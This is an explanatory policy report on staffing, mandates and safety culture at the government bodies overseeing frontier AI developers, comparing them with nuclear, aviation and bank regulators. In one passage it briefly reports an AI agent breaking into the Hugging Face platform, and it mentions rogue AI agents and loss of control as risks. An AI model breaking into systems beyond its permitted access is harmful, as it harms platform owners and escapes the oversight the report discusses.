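# Safety culture and institutional capacity in the government bodies that regulate frontier AI developers

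## What frontier AI regulators do, and what safety culture means for them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In recent years, several governments have passed laws on how these companies must handle the most serious risks of their models, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or its developer losing control of it. Regulators are the public bodies that enforce these laws, with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Other public bodies, called evaluation institutes, test models for the government but cannot compel or punish developers.

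A public body's mandate is the set of aims and tasks that law or government gives it. Whether the body can carry out its mandate depends on its institutional capacity, meaning its staff, expertise, money, powers, access and procedures. It also depends on its safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that lead people to give safety issues the attention their significance warrants. Safety culture is harder to see from outside. Nuclear engineers first used the term for power plants, but it also applies to the officials who oversee them.

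### Who oversees frontier developers

Lawmakers usually identify frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models. According to the National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, SB 53, has the same two thresholds. The European Union's safety rules start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

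The European Commission has the strongest powers of any Western regulator of frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, require corrective measures and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and can fine a company just for refusing an information request (The Next Web). National authorities oversee most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Office's tasks include boosting the uptake of AI as well as investigating infringements (European Commission, *European AI Office*).

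The United States has no federal regulator for frontier developers, but three states have passed their own laws. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports. New York created an office called DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services, and the final version of the law, signed in March 2026, lets that office write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

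| Body | Law | Main powers | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | EU AI Act; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Demand information, test models, order corrective measures, restrict market access | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| DIGIT (New York) | RAISE Act; in force 1 January 2027 | Write rules, register large developers, receive incident reports and risk summaries | $1,000 a day for filing failures |
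| New York attorney general | RAISE Act | Sue developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Receive incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use of models | None of its own |
| California attorney general | SB 53 | Sue developers, receive whistleblowers' reports | $1 million per violation |
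| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act; in force 1 January 2027, most duties from 2028 | Receive incident and audit reports; the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Interim measures on generative AI; since August 2023 | Require a security assessment and registration of algorithms before many public launches | Suspension of the service |
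| Ministry of Science and ICT (South Korea) | AI Basic Act; since January 2026 | Investigate, order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. In the American states, one office collects developers' filings and the attorney general decides whether to sue. The people who know a developer's filings best therefore need to persuade another office before the state sues. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

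The table omits CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) because both are evaluation institutes. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the US Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in autumn 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). It gets access to models through agreements with the companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers could see what the models could do. In June, a presidential order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive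 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The regime is voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls and outside audits that six companies signed at the White House in September (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

An account of regulators still has to include the institutes. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* notes that CAISSI has a part in the federal framework for testing models before deployment. It is the closest thing Washington has to a frontier AI regulator. Institutes also build up knowledge of how to test models, which regulators need and mostly lack. They face the cultural problem acutely, because a body that sees models only with the developers' consent always has a reason to word its findings gently.

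### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread quickly, before anyone had defined it precisely. INSAG tried to do so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

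The definition covers structures as well as attitudes. Management supplies a framework of policies, clear responsibilities and resources, and individuals respond to it. INSAG held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It also accepted that attitudes are intangible and proposed judging them by their visible effects, such as whether staff stop and think when something unexpected happens.

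INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added an appendix of awkward questions, some for governments and regulators. It asked whether the regulator's budget had kept pace with the industry's growth, what proportion of the regulator's technical experts had practical design or operating experience, and how far the regulator relied on the company's own internal safety processes. Thirty-five years later, these are fair questions for the AI Office or DIGIT.

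### Safety culture inside the regulator

INSAG-4 already stated that an effective safety culture should pervade the regulator's own organisation, but it gave the point little more than a paragraph and a page of questions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency covers it more fully in *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2016), a guidance booklet from a task group with members from fourteen countries. The booklet sets out five principles.

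1. Leadership for safety at every level. Leaders put safety ahead of schedules and budgets, invite criticism and secure the resources the work needs. A manager who overrules a staff member takes full responsibility for the decision and explains it.
2. Individual responsibility. Staff answer for their own decisions and check one another's work. They need "moral courage" to make the right decision even when it brings them into conflict with the company, and leaders are to back them when they do.
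3. Co-operation and open communication. Staff question established practice. Leaders maintain formal channels for dissent, for example a procedure for declining to concur in a decision, and whoever raises a concern hears how it ended.
4. A systematic view of the whole. Staff consider the long-term consequences of the regulator's own decisions and concentrate on the largest hazards. Leaders keep the rules clear without dictating every detail, because the prime responsibility for safety stays with the company.
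5. Continuous improvement. Leaders give time and money to self-assessment and training, and staff record past decisions so that their successors can learn from them. The regulator also opens itself to peer review, in which officials of other countries' regulators assess it against an agreed standard.

The agency considers each principle necessary and none sufficient. Much of the list would suit any well-run office, but the principles are harder to follow when they conflict with each other or with the rest of the regulator's job. For example, the agency concedes that companies may hold back information if they know that a regulator committed to openness might have to publish it. The fourth principle also creates a conflict, because a regulator should push companies to do better than the rules require but must not start making their safety decisions for them.

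AI law has the same tension. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Officials can check only that a framework exists and that the developer followed it, or they can also assess whether the framework is any good. How often they make that further assessment will depend on their habits, not on the text of the law.

The booklet also claims that a regulator's culture "profoundly impacts" the culture of the companies it oversees, which is the main reason to care about the regulator's culture. Officials influence companies through their daily inspection work, their relationships with company staff, and what they visibly care about. For instance, if inspectors treat a complete file as proof of safety, a company will learn to produce complete files. A regulator that interferes in everything also does damage, because it can weaken a company's sense that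 safety is its own job.

This is the considered judgement of experienced regulators. The agency offers no measurements to support it and says that methods for assessing a regulator's culture still need work. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on contact, and AI regulators have little contact with developers. Nuclear inspectors deal with a plant's employees daily. A large developer in California sends the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, plus a report if something goes badly wrong. The AI Office may have closer contact with developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with providers. For now, a state office's culture probably has much less effect on a frontier developer than a nuclear inspectorate's has on a plant.

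### Ability to act and will to act

Bank regulation supplies a second pair of ideas, the ability to act and the will to act. Most countries entered the 2008 financial crisis with broadly similar rules for banks but differed in how they supervised them. Supervision means continuing contact with a company and inspection of it, as distinct from writing rules or punishing breaches. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), including José Viñals and Jonathan Fiechter, concluded that governments were improving the rules and neglecting the supervisors. In *The Making of Good Supervision*, Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) wrote that a supervisor needs both the ability and the will to act.

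In the paper, subtitled *Learning to Say "No"*, ability is close to what this report calls institutional capacity: resources, legal authority, sensible organisation and good working relations with other agencies. Will is a regulator's readiness to step in early, intrude on a company's decisions, doubt what everybody believes and make decisions that nobody will thank it for.

Elliott and colleagues trace a regulator's will to act largely to institutional arrangements rather than temperament: a clear mandate, operational independence combined with accountability, skilled staff, and a relationship with industry that avoids regulatory capture. Capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, gets regulation to consistently serve it instead of the public. Viñals (2010), in *It's Hip to Be Square*, added that supervisors have to resist "collective euphoria" and need political support to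 do so. The nuclear agency's "moral courage" is much the same quality in a single official. The two accounts complement each other because a brave inspector won't last long without legal protection, and an independent agency can still be timid.

The IMF (2015) reviewed 120 country assessments and found that in more than a third of them, including those of some of the most advanced economies, supervision fell short of international standards in several areas. It attributed this to both a lack of ability and a lack of will, which are hard to tell apart from outside. An agency that never orders a company to change anything may lack the staff to find problems, or it may find them and be unwilling to act. The two need different remedies, because more money would fix only the staff shortage.

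AI regulators' ability to supervise is limited because developers know far more than they do about the models and their risks. One response is to let the company or a private auditor carry out part of the checking, as Illinois will do from 2028. Regulators' will to act is mostly untested. The AI Office now has the legal authority that the IMF counted as part of ability, and Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

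### How far older industries are a guide

AI regulators have almost no record to study. The AI Office has held its full powers for four months, and New York's law is not yet in force. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking have long records, and after some disasters investigators went through their files and questioned their staff. The concept of safety culture has already spread beyond nuclear power, and the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG 15* (2014) calls it a vital element in discussions about safety in many industries. In New York, DIGIT sits inside the state's financial regulator, so it will presumably inherit some of the habits of bank supervisors. Jones Walker describes that regulator as having a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement.

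Evidence about how officials behave carries over best, because it depends little on the technology. This includes evidence about whether a junior official's warning reaches the top, or what happens to an agency that gets most of its information from the companies it oversees. Evidence about particular tools carries over less well, and licensing is the clearest case. A nuclear plant cannot run without the regulator's permission, while none of the American or European laws in the table requires anyone to approve a model before release. New York requires a disclosure statement, but this is a registration. The AI Office has to open a case if it wants to stop a model, because it has no permission to withhold.

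The National Law Review expects the Illinois law to cover only a handful of developers. Nuclear regulators can compare the number and severity of incidents across many plants and see which one is drifting from the norm, but five or six developers are too few for a meaningful average. With so few companies, even a modest office can get to know each one well, though regulatory capture also tends to begin with close acquaintance.

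Much of the Nuclear Energy Agency's advice is about preserving knowledge over the long life of a plant, from design to decommissioning, whereas what AI officials know quickly goes out of date. In February 2025, CAISI and the company Scale AI announced a partnership to build tests, but they didn't publish the first one, a set of 600 chemistry questions, until October 2026, FedScoop reports. Developers had released several generations of models in between. In July 2026, days before the AI Office's powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in what Soares calls the first reported case of its kind.

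The comparison is weakest on technical standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the voluntary testing of AI with the testing of cars, for which the US government runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the results and sets national standards. No test of an AI model has that standing. Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions secret because models learn widely distributed tests, after which a good score means little. When Illinois debated its audits, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. TechNet has an interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. The European Commission itself proposed delaying its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until technical standards are ready, according to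 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A nuclear inspector who wants to say no can often cite a limit that the plant has exceeded, while an AI official will more often have to rely on judgement alone, against a developer with more experts.

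## How an agency's mandate shapes its safety work

How readily officials step in depends partly on their agency's other goals. Governments have often given one agency a dual mandate to help an industry grow and to keep it safe. When such an agency fails, critics usually suspect regulatory capture, but economists offer another explanation that applies even if every official is honest and the industry never lobbies.

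### Why the aim that is easier to measure wins

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. The worker has limited attention, so more effort on one task leaves less for the others. The worker chooses efforts t to maximise α·μ(t) − C(t), where μ(t) is the performance the employer observes, α is the reward per unit of that performance and C(t) is the cost of the effort. A task that barely affects μ(t) earns the worker almost nothing, however much the employer cares about it.

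"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" uses the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper's model supports this concern. If one task is hard to measure, the employer should weaken the rewards for every task that competes with it for the worker's attention, and may do best to pay a fixed wage.

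Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, who can either process licence applications or look for hazards nobody has noticed yet. The value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less than the last. If both kinds matter equally to the public, an even split is best. But the legislators who set the budget see every finished licence and only a third of the value of the hazard work, because they can't observe the accidents it prevents. The agency therefore earns the most credit from them with 90 people on licences and 10 on hazards, which makes its hazard work worth 55% less than under an even split. If a deadline then doubles the credit for licences, the split becomes 97 and 3.

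*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this reasoning to US federal agencies. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus, but it can hold unpleasant hearings, cut the budget or shrink the agency's jurisdiction. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect hard-to-measure goals that interfere with easily measured ones. The prediction applies even if officials want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure that they do. The problem mostly disappears when work on one goal also advances the other.

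Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which had to both supply timber and protect wild land. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to logging. In 1964 Congress reserved for itself the power to designate wilderness. An agency could in principle stop neglecting a secondary goal by finding better ways to measure it, but Biber doubts that many will, because their history and the professions they recruit from favour the main goal.

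Biber sets aside who lobbies for each goal, but lobbying usually makes the imbalance worse. An industry has companies, employees and members of Congress from the places where it operates to defend its interests. People whose lives a regulator saved by preventing an accident don't know it, so they are unlikely to lobby for safety.

### What separation changed

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. Governments have tried the same with agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that this made it a poor safety regulator. In 1974 Congress split it, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to what became the Department of Energy. Even as a separate agency, the NRC still had to learn how to enforce its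 rules. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, traces much of today's nuclear regulation to the reforms that followed, which included a separate enforcement office.

Congress changed less at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1996 it dropped the FAA's duty to promote air travel but moved no function to another agency. The statute that Biber quotes, from 2000, still required the administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". Twenty years later, a survey of the FAA's safety culture found "role confusion" and a perception that the agency's safety organisation was moving away from its safety mission (McBride 2021, *The Safety Culture of the Regulator*). A congressional investigation into the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX later found that senior FAA managers had gone against their own technical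 experts to support Boeing's business interests.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw the safety of American offshore drilling, promoted its development and collected the government's oil and gas revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) examines that diagnosis, and Honigsberg agreed with it in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). MMS had granted hundreds of exemptions from its rules and had let companies draft rules to suit themselves.

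Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, considers this explanation incomplete because politicians also shaped MMS's priorities. Middlebury's *Why Agencies Fail* says that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. Since October 2011, separate bodies have handled revenue, leasing and safety, but all three stayed in the Interior Department, and the break-up did not change what Congress wanted. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, MMS itself had been split off from the US Geological Survey, which had failed to balance collecting royalties with doing science.

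Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside that ministry. The move addressed the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but the IAEA's report on the accident, which McBride summarises, listed other faults that a move alone can't fix. Several bodies had shared the work, and it wasn't clear which of them could issue binding orders. Inspections followed a rigid programme that made new problems hard to spot. Staff attitudes need separate work too, and McBride describes a training course in which a regulator takes staff of every kind to the Fukushima Daiichi site.

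These agencies became examples because something had gone wrong, so they can't show whether agencies with mixed mandates do worse on average. Carrigan tested this on 144 US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores out of 100 for their programmes' results. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points after controlling for funding and for either political leanings or the parent department.

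The mixed agencies scored almost the same on both halves of their work, 49.0 and 48.2, although the theory predicts that one half will crowd out the other. Perhaps a mixed mandate makes an agency worse at everything it does. Or the scores may miss the damage, because they rate agencies on goals that could be measured. The budget office was also rating its own government's programmes, and agencies with conservative leanings did better under a Republican president.

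### The case for keeping promotion and safety together

Carrigan nevertheless concludes that one agency with two jobs can be better than two agencies, because the jobs may need the same knowledge. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set interest rates and to lend in a crisis. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman responsible for it. Congress also gathered consumer protection into a new bureau, formally inside the Federal Reserve but with its own head, whom the president appoints. These changes raised the standing of two neglected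 functions while keeping them connected to the Federal Reserve's other work.

Biber adds that splitting an agency often just moves the conflict. If separate agencies handled logging, mining and recreation on the same land, whoever coordinated them would face the same trade-off. Congress has other tools. Since 1970 it has required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major projects. To write the studies, agencies had to hire biologists and pollution experts, who brought their own professional loyalties. Congress can also give a second agency the right to comment on the first one's decisions or to block them. Blocking works better but leads to more disputes and lawsuits.

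Officials who fund AI research or buy AI systems learn things about models that a small regulator would struggle to find out. This is a strong reason for them to be in regular contact with the regulator's staff, but a weaker reason to put both groups under the same leadership.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new mission

A regulator whose only aim is safety has the opposite weakness. It tends to be too cautious, because an accident at a plant it licensed is much more visible than the electricity lost when it doesn't approve a plant. Both major US parties came to believe that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this problem.

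The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, as an NRC staff paper explains. In the version it adopted in January 2025, the NRC describes itself as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). The previous statement began with licensing and regulating, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*.

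President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In the order, the White House noted that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. It blamed the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks without regard for the cost. Nuclear plants also struggled to compete with cheap natural gas (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*), so the NRC isn't the only cause. The order makes facilitating nuclear power part of the commission's mission. It also gives the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on keeping old ones running, and enforces both limits by capping the fees the NRC can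 charge.

In terms of the multitask model, the White House attached a deadline and money to licensing, the task that was already easier to measure. Licensing has sped up, as expected. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Meanwhile, Nilsen saw an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said it would spare the inspectors stationed at each plant.

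The commission has also reorganised. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a plan to put licensing and inspection in the same units, with a single point of accountability. This should improve coordination, but it also puts inspection, which is hard to measure, under managers who face licensing deadlines.

In October 2026 the NRC set limits of 18, 12 and 6 months for contested licensing hearings, depending on their complexity. Hearings will now start before staff finish their technical review (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the commission's safety research, and it loses its authority to recommend new rules and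 get an answer within 90 days (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The committee's role resembles that of Biber's second agency with a right to comment, and the NRC is reducing it as the pressure for speed grows.

The NRC says that its safety standards haven't changed, and it can still slow a project down. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that in October the agency gave the fuel company Orano more time to answer questions about a uranium enrichment plant and moved the expected end of its review from April to June 2027. The agency also called the plant's structural design criteria a "high-impact technical issue". Congress's auditors at the GAO interviewed officials and outside parties for *Nuclear Power*, and most were not worried about safety, according to Freedom Bunker. This evidence doesn't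 settle much, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that two years without one wouldn't show whether the regulator is doing its job well.

The clearest return to the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974 is at the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power and now also judges the safety of some test reactors. Another order from May 2025 had the department authorise these reactors itself, without an NRC licence, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in three of them by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Since October, companies have been able to reuse data from such projects when they apply for a commercial licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics objected, some arguing that this could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still do its own review, according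 to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### Where governments have put AI oversight

The multitask model fits AI well because governments can count investment, data centres and the share of businesses that use AI, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is.

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State because of that mission. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and commission a study of taking it out of NIST, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security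 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license the auditors who check developers.

Moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department would probably achieve less than supporters hope. The War Department buys AI and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so neither would be neutral. UK AISI is also in a department that is meant to help the AI industry grow, yet Transformer credits it with more influence than CAISSI. Commerce used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, despite its mission to promote growth. CAISSI appears to have run tests only days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

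The centre's main problem is that nobody has to listen to it. In Biber's scheme, it is an agency that can only comment. Moving it to a new department wouldn't change that or stop the White House from removing its directors. Legally requiring the officials who make the decisions to respond to its findings would probably help more.

The AI Office combines promotion and enforcement more openly. The European Commission lists six units in the office, and only two have regulation or safety in their names. The others cover robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good". The office also backs GenAI4EU, a programme to bring generative AI into 14 industrial sectors. The conflict is milder than the one at MMS, because the companies the office wants to help are mostly European users of AI, while most of the frontier developers it polices are American. But many of those European companies build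 on American models, so an order restricting a model would still hurt the adoption that the office's other units are working to increase.

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, policed the internet before it took on AI. The interim measures on generative AI that it enforces create a dual mandate by committing the state to give development and security equal weight. The larger distortion may be in how the agency treats different security risks. Its original job is to control what people read online, and it can check a chatbot's answers on forbidden subjects by asking enough questions. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is harder and further from the staff's experience, so Biber's theory predicts that this risk will get less attention.

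New York has avoided the classic conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, because DIGIT's parent, the Department of Financial Services, has a duty to foster the state's financial industry but none to promote AI. Neglect is the likelier danger. Agencies underperform on whatever they regard as secondary, and a department of bank and insurance examiners could easily see AI that way. From January 2028, according to Mondaq (2026), DIGIT must report anonymised information on safety incidents to the governor and legislature, along with any recommendations for changing the law. This works against neglect by giving legislators at least some view of the work that is hardest to observe.

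## Staff, pay and budgets

The bodies that oversee frontier developers are small. UK AISI has the most staff but no power over companies. The AI Office, the most powerful of these bodies, can fine companies and has about 38 people working on the safety of the most capable models.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) | About £66 million a year (September 2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
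| AI Office | 145, of whom 38 in the AI safety unit (July 2026) | €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| DIGIT (New York) | First full-time employee named in September 2026 | $10.4 million to put the RAISE Act into effect |

### Counting the people and the money

Published counts of staff in the AI Office's safety unit range from 36 to more than 40. Before enforcement began in August 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares it had 38. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts it at 36, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing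 on Politico, puts it at 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times count of about 40 from September. Staff turnover or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain these small differences. Another 34 people work in the office's regulation and compliance team. Together the two teams make up half of the office.

The 38 additional people are separate from the 38 already in the safety unit. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes them as an expansion under way. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably right. The office has missed a hiring target before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles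 are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to more than 160, but seven months after the deadline it had 145.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, so Transformer estimates its 2026 budget at about $15 million. Comparisons with Britain differ because only some include the loan. Transformer includes it and finds that UK AISI has almost six times as much money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's.

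The House bill that would write CAISSI into law provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, possibly for two reasons. FedScoop reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources cite a House rule that stops such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

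UK AISI spends roughly $350,000 a year per member of staff, including computing and research costs. At that rate, $20 million would support a team of about 56 people, and $100 million would support an agency of about 280.

Britain keeps adding money. UK AISI received £240 million in 2025, evidently to cover several years, since Mint's *AI oversight* gives its annual budget as about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the security package partly as a way to give investors confidence and speed up the adoption of AI, so the institute is growing partly because its department also has a mandate to promote AI. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will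 investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). The new unit will presumably compete with UK AISI for many of the same specialists.

New York's $10.4 million is slightly more than Congress gives CAISSI in a year. It will pay for IT systems as well as staff, and in September the state hadn't said how large DIGIT would be, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. On 21 September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The announcement came about six weeks before developers were due to start registering and just over three months before the law was due to take effect.

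### Why the AI Office hires slowly

If the AI Office wants another specialist who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, it first needs a post. The Commission can propose one, but the money comes through the EU's annual budget procedure, so a need that officials notice in spring may not become a vacancy until the following year.

Transformer found that the office had recently advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical employees at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Because EU pay scales are rigid, a manager who finds the right person can't offer much more than the advertised salary.

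The candidate also has to be an EU citizen, and there is pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this balance and attributed it to an unspoken political wish. The pressure shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States for the pay, and that many who stay in Europe prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

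Those who still apply wait several months. Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that some candidates had taken other jobs in the meantime. The wait is probably more harmful than it seems, because the applicants with the most offers are the most likely to drop out.

Some recruits also leave early. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. tportal reports that Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission at the start of 2025 and has since left. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain told the site that more money wouldn't be enough, and that the Commission also needed to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication.

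The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, also led the unit during that time. In those eighteen months the office oversaw the code of practice on how developers can comply with the law, and recruited much of the team that now enforces it. A unit without its own head can still do technical work, but it has nobody whose main job is to argue for staff posts or to back a junior official in a dispute with a developer.

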